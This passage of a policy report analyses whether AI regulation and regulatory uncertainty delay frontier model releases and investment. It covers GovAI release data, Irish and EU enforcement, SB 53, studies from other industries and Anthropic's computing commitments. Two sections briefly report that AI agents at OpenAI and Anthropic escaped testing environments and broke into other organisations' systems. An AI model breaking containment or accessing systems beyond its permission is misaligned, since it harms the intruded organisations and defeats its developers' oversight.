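Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rate of any company in the study. It owns large social networks, so it has more personal data to train on than the others and more ways to conflict with the GDPR. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes one such conflict. In May 2024, Meta announced that it would train a language model on its users' data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of technology companies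 with European headquarters in Ireland, found that Meta's notices confused people and that its objection form was hard to use. Meta paused the training.

In that case a rule did affect training, but only on European users' data, and Meta could continue training on other data. The same regulator went further against X in 2024, obtaining an interim injunction over the use of personal data to train Grok. A modest safety bill contains no comparable power to stop developers from using training data.

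### The Irish regulator's own figures

The Irish regulator's published figures offer a partial check on GovAI's. Between 2021 and 2025 the regulator discussed about 180 AI products with companies, usually before launch. According to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), 95 percent of them launched without any delay attributable to those discussions, and nine launches were delayed or cancelled after the regulator intervened. The regulator began counting generative AI separately in 2023. The 2024 figure for generative AI below is the total of 143 minus the figures for 2023 and 2025.

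| Year | Generative AI products discussed | AI launches delayed or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not counted separately | 0 |
| 2022 | Not counted separately | 1 |
| 2023 | 25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 36 | 4 |
| 2025 | 82 | 3 |

This 5 percent rate is less than half of GovAI's 11 percent for the EU, but the two counts cover different things. The regulator's count includes facial recognition and recommender systems as well as language models, and its nine cases leave out companies that decided on their own to stay away. The regulator also has an interest in showing that its supervision does not obstruct business.

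A company can also hide a delay by planning for it. The regulator wants at least eight weeks to examine a product before launch. Like the audits discussed earlier, this review adds no time if it runs alongside the engineering. A company that finishes the product and then waits loses eight weeks, even if it launches on the planned date. Many companies contact the regulator much later than it would like. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) adds that vague claims of compliance, without evidence, may lead the regulator to ask for a pause.

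### Why delays became rarer

GovAI found that delays and missing releases generally became less common over time. It found no model released publicly in the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or the UK late. It suggests that regulators may have made the rules clearer, or that the companies may have changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with larger compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

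If the first explanation is right, legislators could reduce delays by explaining a law early, without weakening it. The dates give this explanation some support. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists an opinion on AI models that Europe's data protection authorities issued jointly in December 2024. The following year, the commission discussed more than twice as many generative AI products as before, but the number of delayed or cancelled launches fell from four to three. If all of those launches involved generative AI, the rate fell from one in nine to about one in 27. Counts this small could easily change that much by chance, and improvements in companies' compliance departments would have produced the same pattern.

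The dates fit less well in the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office published the findings of its two-year review of model developers only in October 2026, after the months in which GovAI found no delays. Companies may have learned what the office wanted while the review was under way. But National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers still did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information. They were releasing models in the UK on time without having settled a basic question under data protection law.

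A change in the mix of companies could also explain some of the fall. Suppose Meta delays 26 percent of its European releases and its rivals delay 5 percent. If Meta's share of all releases dropped from 30 to 10 percent, the overall delay rate would fall from about 11 to 7 percent without any company changing its behaviour. Chance could explain part of the most recent result. At the long-run EU rate of 11 percent, 20 releases in a row would avoid a delay about one time in ten.

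Developers had also begun to offer some of their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. GovAI's examples are GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. These models don't count as public releases, so they don't raise the rate of delays, even though a European company outside the selected group could not use them. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns, including the export controls on Anthropic's models, may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

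Researchers could separate the two main explanations by looking at which delays disappeared. Clearer data protection rules should mainly have helped products trained on personal data, especially those using images and audio. If companies had become more commercial, delays from missing languages and unfinished products should also have fallen.

New products can raise new regulatory questions even after regulators have settled the old ones. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on December 4, concerns AI agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. After talks with the regulator, several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages collected in this way. Losing this data might make some future models slightly worse, but the regulator did not report any postponed training runs.

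### Progress since SB 53 took effect

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and frontier AI progress did not visibly slow in the law's first months. The record score on the ECI rose 12 points in the year before the law took effect, from 142.7 to 154.7. By September 2026 it had reached 167, a pace of about 17 points a year.

This does not show that the law did no harm. Both rates depend on only three scores, and record models typically fall about 1.2 points above or below Epoch AI's trend line. If the record at the start of 2026 had been 1.2 points higher, the two rates would have been about 13 and 15 points a year. If all three scores are equally noisy, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points a year, so a five-point gap could plausibly be noise.

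Even if progress really accelerated, it could still have been slower than it would have been without the law. If the companies would otherwise have gained 18.3 points a year, a law that slowed them by 7 percent would have reduced that to 17. Before the law took effect, developers must also have already trained the models they released in the first weeks of 2026, so the early part of the period barely tests the law's effect.

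There is also little reason to think SB 53 caused the faster pace, since publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to raise a model's test scores within eight months.

The scores are still useful evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If SB 53 had halved the pace of progress, the companies would have gained 34 points a year without it, well over twice Epoch's recent trend, and nothing else about 2026 suggests that they were about to progress that fast.

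### Compliance and enforcement in California

Outsiders can check only part of what SB 53 requires, because companies send the incident reports and the summaries of internal use to the state. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incident reports, beginning January 1, 2027. In November 2026, more than a year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still discussing the choices California had to make in implementing it.

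By early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for a late or cancelled model, and California's attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under it. The lack of complaints is some evidence that the law has caused no long delays. Several large developers opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, and a company that SB 53 had delayed by a month would have a good example to show Congress while the White House is asking for a national law to override state laws. A company might not notice a delay of a few days, or might not think it worth a public complaint.

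The lack of penalties may mean that companies have complied, or that the state has not looked closely. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that several American states were already investigating. It does not report which states or under which laws.

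### The EU's first year without penalties

Compliance with the EU's duties is easier to observe, because the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Many did not publish one on time. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one.

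GovAI found that no public release between January and May reached the EU late. OpenAI and Google were therefore selling new models in Europe while a required document was missing. Companies can't be delayed by a duty they haven't carried out, so the Act's first year is poor evidence of how much full compliance would delay releases.

There is better evidence that this duty costs little to meet. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five published summaries, mostly from small open-source teams. Four passed, and only Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The best came from the Swiss project behind the Apertus model. If a small research team could write a good summary, a lack of money or staff probably isn't what stopped OpenAI. Large developers had reason to hesitate anyway, because copyright holders could use a detailed list of sources against them in court.

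More summaries appeared in the run-up to August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin academic group AIAL, counted 39 summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing. Most of those it graded received a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL acknowledged that one might be enough for both if Sol was built on Luna. The grades are based on AIAL's reading of the law, and no regulator has confirmed them.

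GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. But its data cover only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

Small companies describe European regulation more negatively. In a trade group's survey, nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). But 44 percent of small American companies said the same, although the US has no comparable national AI law, so at most the difference of about 16 percentage points might reflect Europe's heavier rules. The trade group also campaigns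 for lighter rules. Few of these companies would train frontier models whatever the rules were.

### Since the Commission could impose fines

The Commission's new powers are much stronger than California's. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

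So far, the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By October, officials were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that such a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation. Answering a request takes lawyers and engineers some time, but a company can do it while its next model is training.

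OpenAI and Anthropic faced a second round of questions in November about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a reporting deadline is of little use until the company has better monitoring, and the engineering work to build it could take longer than filling out any form.

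No frontier developer appears to have publicly attributed a delayed or withheld model to the AI Act since August. In the best-known European delay of the autumn, Apple launched a new version of Siri in September without making it available on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU. Apple did not give its exact reasons, according to IT Pro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. An analyst who spoke to IT Pro blamed a long dispute over how closed Apple's systems are, which has little to do with testing models for severe risks. British users got the new Siri. As with Claude 3 Opus, the product already existed but was not available in the EU.

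A more serious test may come soon. In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

The AI Act generally exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during the companies' internal work. If it did, developers would have to consider European law while still testing a model internally. A new precaution at that stage could delay a model everywhere, so comparing American and European release dates would not reveal the delay.

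## What do studies of other industries show about uncertain rules?

Frontier AI laws are too new to show whether uncertainty about future rules changes what developers do. Companies in other industries have faced such uncertainty for decades, and economists have compared those that faced more of it with those that faced less. The theory of waiting predicts that a firm will postpone a commitment if it may soon learn that a severe rule is coming, but will hurry if acting early exempts it from the rule. Researchers have found examples of both responses.

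### Investment across American companies

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared companies' capital spending with an index of policy uncertainty that Baker, Bloom and Davis had built from news coverage. When the index doubled, quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7 percent on average, according to Purdue University (2017). The index nearly tripled during the financial crisis, and Gulen thought the increase might explain almost a third of a 32 percent fall in investment.

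Recessions make these figures hard to interpret, because a slump makes policy less predictable and also leaves companies with fewer customers. Comparing companies helps somewhat, since investment fell more at those that could not easily undo their investments, as the theory of waiting predicts, and at those that depended on government spending. But the index covers economic policy in general, so it cannot show how uncertainty about one kind of law would affect investment.

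Suppose the average result did apply to a frontier developer, and a doubling of uncertainty about AI rules cut its computing budget by 8.7 percent. A budget growing fourfold a year would then reach any given size about 24 days late. A delay of ten weeks, roughly the shortest that analysts would probably detect, would require a cut of about 23 percent, and uncertainty would have to double almost three times to cause it.

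A rich developer may also respond less to uncertainty than the average company. Alfaro, Bloom and Lin (2018), in *The Finance Uncertainty Multiplier*, compared American firms with different exposure to swings in policy, exchange rates and energy prices, partly to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of recessions. They concluded that difficulty in raising money amplifies and prolongs the damage from uncertainty. A developer with large profits from other businesses has some protection against this, but one that must raise money from investors before building each new data centre has less than its size suggests.

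### Renewable energy in states that had changed their minds

In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) studied a case where investors could judge a government by its record. Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewable sources. These standards create demand for wind and solar plants, which at the time usually cost more to run than coal or gas plants. If a state drops its standard, a plant built to meet it loses much of its value, and the owner cannot easily move it.

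Fabrizio used an earlier reform to identify the states most likely to drop a standard. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition, and eight later repealed them. *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), an earlier presentation of her results, gives averages for the states that adopted renewable standards. In states without a repeal, companies added 28 megawatts of renewable capacity per year before the standard and 204 after it. In states with a repeal, the figure rose only from 45 to 108. After adjusting for electricity prices, existing capacity, local politics and other differences, she found no significant increase in the states with a repeal.

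Fabrizio checked whether the states with a repeal differed in other ways that affected investment, or had adopted different kinds of standard, and found no sign of either. But eight repeals is a small sample. The comparison may also exaggerate the national loss, because a company that avoided one state could have built its plant in another.

The number of proposed bills is a poor guide to this kind of risk. Holburn (2012) compared Texas, where legislators had proposed more than 25 bills to change or repeal the renewable energy standard since 1999, with Ontario. All of the Texas bills failed, and the standard stayed stable because legislators had written it into law. In Ontario, successive ministers could change targets and prices by issuing directives. Investment there fell short, and renewable energy firms named policy instability as a major reason in surveys. By this reasoning, an AI developer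 should worry less about how many bills are proposed than about whether an official can restrict a model overnight, as the federal government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The renewable energy findings apply more closely to investment in compliance than to AI model development. In Fabrizio's study, the companies feared losing a policy that helped them. Safety laws do not create the demand for frontier models, so a developer would lose nothing comparable if a court struck one down. But a developer that expects Congress to override the Illinois audit requirement has less reason to hire and train people for it. Doubt about whether state laws will survive might therefore reduce safety work without slowing model development.

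### The first device of its kind

Companies usually cannot sell a new high-risk medical device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the wait for the first company to bring a new type of device to the agency with the wait for those that followed. She used 30 years of data and found that pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

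A pioneer might wait longer because regulators do not yet understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what the application should contain. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* describes how Stern separated these two explanations. Unsettled application requirements appear to matter more. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that pioneers' delays shrank when regulators issued objective guidance.

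Frontier developers are often pioneers in this sense, because their newest models can do things that no earlier model could. If they needed approval before release and the first model of each new kind took 7.2 months longer, the delay would equal about 8.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of progress. Outsiders would almost certainly notice a gap that large between planned and actual release dates. But none of the three state laws requires approval, so a developer that is unsure what its transparency report should contain can publish its best attempt and release the model.

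Unclear standards like those Meta complained of in SB 1047 can prolong testing even without an approval process. Stern's work suggests that an agency could shorten such delays by publishing guidance, without changing the requirement.

### Separating a rule from doubt about it

Strict rules for medical devices can also reduce choice and delay products, even when companies know what the rules require. An article published by LSE compares the supply of coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and Europe. The FDA required a large randomised trial, but European regulators often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group. European doctors could choose from 39 stents, while American doctors had 11. The stents that reached America arrived almost a year after their European launch.

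Although 81 percent of the stent products sold in Europe never entered the American market, they made up only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used. Europeans also took more risk, because new stents reached them with less evidence that they worked. Some of the American delay may have come from companies choosing to launch elsewhere first, and some pioneers would also have faced unclear requirements. Even so, a strict and fairly well understood rule seems to have delayed products at least as much as the uncertainty that Stern measured.

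In international trade, by contrast, companies face uncertainty but hardly any current burden. A company that wants to export must first pay for distributors, marketing and changes to its product, and it cannot recover those costs if a foreign government later raises tariffs. Handley and Limao, in *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, provide evidence that fewer firms enter export markets when trade policy is uncertain. They also show that a trade agreement can be valuable to exporters even if current tariffs are zero, because it makes a future increase less likely.

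This study most closely resembles the position of a developer under a modest bill, with light duties now and the possibility of heavier ones later. It suggests that a national law ruling out stricter requirements for several years could benefit developers even if it removed no existing duty. But a large tariff can make a profitable exporter unprofitable, so the promise would be valuable to developers only if it protected them against something as severe, such as a ban. By making that promise, legislators would give up the power to respond with stricter requirements if a dangerous capability appeared in the meantime.

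The GDPR both imposed new requirements on companies and left them unsure, for some time, what regulators would accept. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen summarise mixed research on its effects. Some studies found reductions in revenue and venture funding, and some found that companies moved from radically new products towards small improvements. Others found growing demand for privacy-protecting technology. One study of 61 countries found that profits fell by an average of 8 percent, and sales by 2 percent, at firms heavily exposed to European markets.

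These results don't separate the harm caused by the rule from the harm caused by uncertainty about it. As Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note, companies may have chosen safer projects partly because they did not know how to comply with the law. A researcher could help separate the two effects by comparing products whose rules were clarified early with similar products whose rules were clarified late. Uncertainty was probably the larger problem if investment recovered after the guidance, while the requirement itself was the more likely cause if investment stayed low.

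### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The best-documented case of haste comes from North Carolina's pine forests. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. Once the bird lives on private land, federal law forbids the owner to damage its habitat. Under the guidelines at the time, protecting 200 acres for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner who had suitable trees but no woodpeckers could still cut the trees, and young trees would not attract the bird.

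Lueck and Michael followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 and used the number of nearby colonies to measure the risk of restrictions. They estimated that an owner with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand of trees during that period. With 171 colonies, the average for the region where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent. Owners in that region also cut their trees at ages up to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few colonies did.

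A small number of owners probably accounted for most of this change. If a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would fall by three years. Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies. They could not tell whether the law saved more habitat than this on land where the birds already lived.

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. Lueck and Michael used one-sided tests, and several of their main estimates would narrowly miss statistical significance under the usual two-sided tests. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber. Similarly, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months,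 according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

In later work, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the government had roughly halved the area that owners had to protect for each woodpecker colony. From 1995, it also promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers no further restrictions if more birds arrived. The first change made the rule cheaper for owners and the second made it more predictable, so we cannot say which did more to stop the early cutting.

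Cutting early also cost landowners little. Those who grew pines only for timber would normally have cut them at 30 to 35 years, so cutting them sooner hardly reduced the value of the wood. Frontier developers have more to lose by rushing, so only a strict law that exempted existing models would give them as strong a reason to hurry. The woodpecker case suggests that some would then do so before it was certain that the law would apply to them.

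Tax credits with a deadline give companies a similar reason to start early, and the rush can slow other projects. RTO Insider reports that American developers completed nearly 40 percent fewer solar projects in the fourth quarter of one year than in the third, because they had turned to starting new projects in time to qualify for tax credits. An AI company that moved engineers to an early release might similarly finish its next model later. Counting only project starts, or only completed projects, would misjudge the pace of the whole industry.

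### An experiment on managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of possible AI regulation directly in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). In August 2019 they surveyed managers at American companies with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail, and kept 1,245 participants after removing unsuitable and careless responses. All read a paragraph about the growing use of AI. A control group then read about general challenges such as bias and safety, while four other groups read about different laws or regulators. When the managers were then asked how many business processes they would use AI in during the following year, the average answer was 3.4.

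| What managers read about | Effect on the number of planned uses of AI |
|---|---|
| The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, a national law requiring companies to disclose how they use AI and what effects it has | About 16 percent fewer |
| The federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry | A smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Existing liability, employment and civil rights law | A larger fall than for the proposed Act, but not by a significant margin |
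| California's consumer privacy law | A fall that became significant only after adjusting for differences among managers and companies |

Random assignment is an advantage of the experiment, because the groups differed only by chance before they read about the laws. But the third result makes the first harder to interpret. Managers planned to use less AI after a reminder of laws that already applied to them, though no new rule had affected them. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. The managers may also have been thinking about lawsuits when they answered, and the effect could fade once they returned to ordinary work.

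Lee and colleagues suggest that a rule from a familiar agency deters managers less than a broad law does. That may be true, but the texts the managers read differed in other ways. Transport managers, who made up almost a fifth of the sample, read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation. This reassurance could have lowered the group's average effect. The text on the proposed Act also gave 2020 as the year it would take effect, so the managers were responding more to an expected rule than to doubt about whether it would come.

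The managers did not significantly reduce their total planned spending on AI. After reading about the proposed Act, they gave three percentage points more of the budget to planning how to use AI, and less to staff training and bought-in software. Planned uses fell more at companies with less than $10 million in revenue. The study measured intentions and not behaviour, as the researchers point out in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a Brookings summary of the published version.

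They also distinguish companies that use AI from companies that produce it, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about the frontier. A hospital manager who plans fewer uses of AI is not deciding when to train a model. If many customers acted on such plans, developers would earn less and might buy fewer chips. But the state laws on frontier AI put almost no duties on those customers, so the laws give them little reason to cut back.

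### Does uncertainty do more harm than regulation?

In their April 2026 review of the wider research for Brookings, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen conclude that uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". They found mixed evidence on the effects of regulation, which can raise costs but also create common standards and build consumers' trust. Studies of uncertainty much more consistently found that it reduced or delayed investment and innovation.

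Their evidence supports the claim about consistency better than the claim about size. Many studies could find that uncertainty does a little harm even if a few strict rules did much more, and the review gives no common measure for comparing the two. One of the studies it cites concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which affects firms mainly through the cost and supply of finance, so it tells us little about a safety law. Stern's pioneers were delayed under a strict approval system, and their confusion about applications would not have arisen without the approval requirement.

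The review also gives little attention to cases where uncertainty makes people act faster. The landowners Lueck and Michael studied acted sooner because they were unsure whether restrictions would reach them. For a question about the pace of AI development, whether developers respond to uncertainty by speeding up or slowing down matters as much as the harm their response does.

The reviewers' practical advice is more convincing. They recommend stable national laws, clear guidance and predictable enforcement, and they warn that President Trump's order against state AI laws may itself create damaging uncertainty. Doubt about duties this light should have little effect on a frontier developer's schedule, but a smaller AI company with one lawyer might have to spend a noticeable part of its budget preparing for several possible outcomes.

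### What carries over to frontier developers

Much of this research applies more to small firms than to companies like OpenAI and Google. In the study of 61 countries, profits fell more at small technology firms after the GDPR, and did not fall significantly at large IT service providers. The managers' experiment and the work on access to finance also suggest larger effects on small firms. A modest bill is therefore more likely to affect start-ups, if it covers them, than the companies leading frontier development.

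Large companies may respond more strongly when timing gives them an advantage. An earlier paper on the woodpecker, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found that industrial forest owners cut timber early when they faced a risk of restrictions, while other private owners did not. A company that manages timber for profit has the staff to follow the rules and the freedom to change its plans. Frontier developers have both, so they could exploit a badly designed deadline even if the duties themselves cost them little.

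The companies in these studies also had more time to wait than AI developers do. A pine takes decades to mature and a new medical device can spend two years in review, while a frontier model may have a successor within a year. A developer that waited 7.2 months would lose most of that model's useful life. Findings about power plants should apply better to data centres, which take years to build and pay back. But if a new rule stopped a developer from training larger models, it could still use its data centre to serve existing ones, whereas a wind farm has fewer alternatives if its state drops its renewable standard.

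None of these studies examined a few companies racing to release the best version of the same product. A forest owner who waits a year still has the trees, and a manager who postpones an AI project for a year may lose little to competitors, but a developer that postpones a model can lose customers to a rival within weeks. Uncertainty would therefore probably delay training runs less than it delayed the decisions in these studies, unless the threatened rule is severe and broad enough that every leading developer expects the others to wait too.

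## How have AI developers and investors reacted to threatened restrictions?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of how a frontier developer invests while the rules are unsettled. On October 26 the company published its S-1, the registration statement that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Companies use it to describe the risks they face and the large payments they have promised to make.

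Anthropic told investors in a document that falling behind would be very damaging. According to thezvi's close reading of it, the company plans to use its models to build better ones and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. It would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Under the theory of waiting, a developer with these beliefs has little reason to postpone a training run alone, even if it fears a new law.

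Anthropic did disclose one delay, but the reason it gave was security, not an expected law. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company as saying it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Companies list even remote dangers in their risk disclosures because shareholders can sue over an omission, so a warning there is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes the risk. Contracts are better evidence, because a developer that seriously expected a ban on training large models would hesitate to order chips for the next decade.

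### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Journalists have reported very different totals for Anthropic's computing contracts because they counted different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure of $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers cloud computing agreements. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that Reuters found $518 billion in an earlier, confidential prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the October filing, where Anthropic had left its own total blank, and reached about $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the total a week later, and it was $895.4 billion according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

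| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel | Equipment leases from the chip designer Broadcom |
| At least $518 billion | Deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD over about a decade | Smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $782 to $807 billion | Every deal with a stated amount in the October document, whether a minimum, an upper limit or an estimate | Deals that Anthropic mentioned but did not describe |
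| $895 to $901 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 | $125 to $150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips and over $20 billion with AMD, because neither deal has a fixed price |

The first two exclusions follow from arithmetic. The Journal named cloud deals worth $338 billion, and adding Broadcom's $161 billion would bring the total well above $450 billion. The six deals in the Reuters story alone total $518 billion. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $414 billion of that, which matches Anthropic's statement that it either cannot cancel about 80 percent or must pay for it regardless of use.

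Anthropic's own total is the most useful figure for judging its long-term exposure, but little of the money is due soon. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 30, 2027, or about 8 percent of the $900.9 billion it disclosed on November 10. Much of the rest is due so far ahead that nobody can predict what the law will be by then.

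Anthropic would find it hard to escape most of these payments. Under the Amazon contract, it must pay the difference if it spends less than $110 billion by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. The exit terms that Tom's Hardware lists mostly apply when a supplier breaks the contract or delivers late. None of them depends on a change in the law, although the full contracts may contain other clauses.

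The largest exception is Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Reuters called xAI. The deal is worth up to $120.5 billion, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Cancelling at full delivery would save Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic could use this right if a strict law reduced its need for chips, but the right would be just as useful if customer demand fell.

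### The cost of leaving chips idle

If Anthropic spread the $450 billion evenly over seven to ten years, it would pay between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion a week. The $70.7 billion due in the coming year comes to about $1.4 billion a week. At that rate, if Anthropic switched off every chip for three weeks while it waited for a regulator, it would leave about $4 billion of computing unused.

These figures are mostly for chips that Anthropic will receive later, and they include chips that serve customers. In the first half of 2026, the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion, or $344 million a week, according to Tom's Hardware. At least two thirds of that, about $228 million a week, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A rule that stopped only a training run would affect part of that $228 million.

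When Anthropic pauses a training run, it can use the chips to answer customers' requests instead. It told investors that it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of the year, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar spent. Chips moved from training would probably earn less than that average, but they would cover their cost if they earned about a dollar for each dollar of computing.

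The shortage became expensive in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. If a six-week pause had freed a quarter of the chips Anthropic used for research in the first half of the year, it would have released about $340 million of computing at existing contract prices. Anthropic could have used that computing to replace about 7 percent of the short-term purchase.

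Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it pauses a training run, so a pause costs it only the difference between what the chips would have produced in training and what they earn elsewhere. A threatened rule is therefore a little more likely to delay a run than the weekly totals suggest. Using the chips to serve customers doesn't shorten the model's delay, although the revenue could pay for more computing later.

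Moving chips will be less profitable if supply catches up with demand. Anthropic could then try to pass some of them on to other companies, but many are Google's specialised TPU processors. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports a credit analyst's warning that TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them.

### Spending while calls for regulation grew

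Anthropic greatly increased its purchase commitments during 2026 while the rules it faced kept changing. Its minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion at the end of June, and the amended filing in November put them at about $314 billion. In the same period, SB 53 took effect, New York rewrote the RAISE Act and Illinois passed its audit law.

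Other AI companies were also raising their spending forecasts even though borrowing had become more expensive, The Straits Times reported in September (*Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, 2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the same weekend that American AI leaders called for a slowdown, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). OpenAI did change its plans to go public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not do so in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety.

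This record is strong evidence that uncertain rules have not stopped investment in data centres, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. Anthropic might have signed even larger contracts if it had felt sure of the law, and nobody outside the company knows what it turned down. It also usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in 2026 mostly reflect decisions from 2025. A company that expected limits on training might also still want the chips to serve its customers.

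Lenders have asked for protection, though not specifically against regulation. In one $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will pay for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up part of the loss, possibly as much as $43 billion. UA.News also describes notes worth up to $42 billion that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to help cover its rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions.

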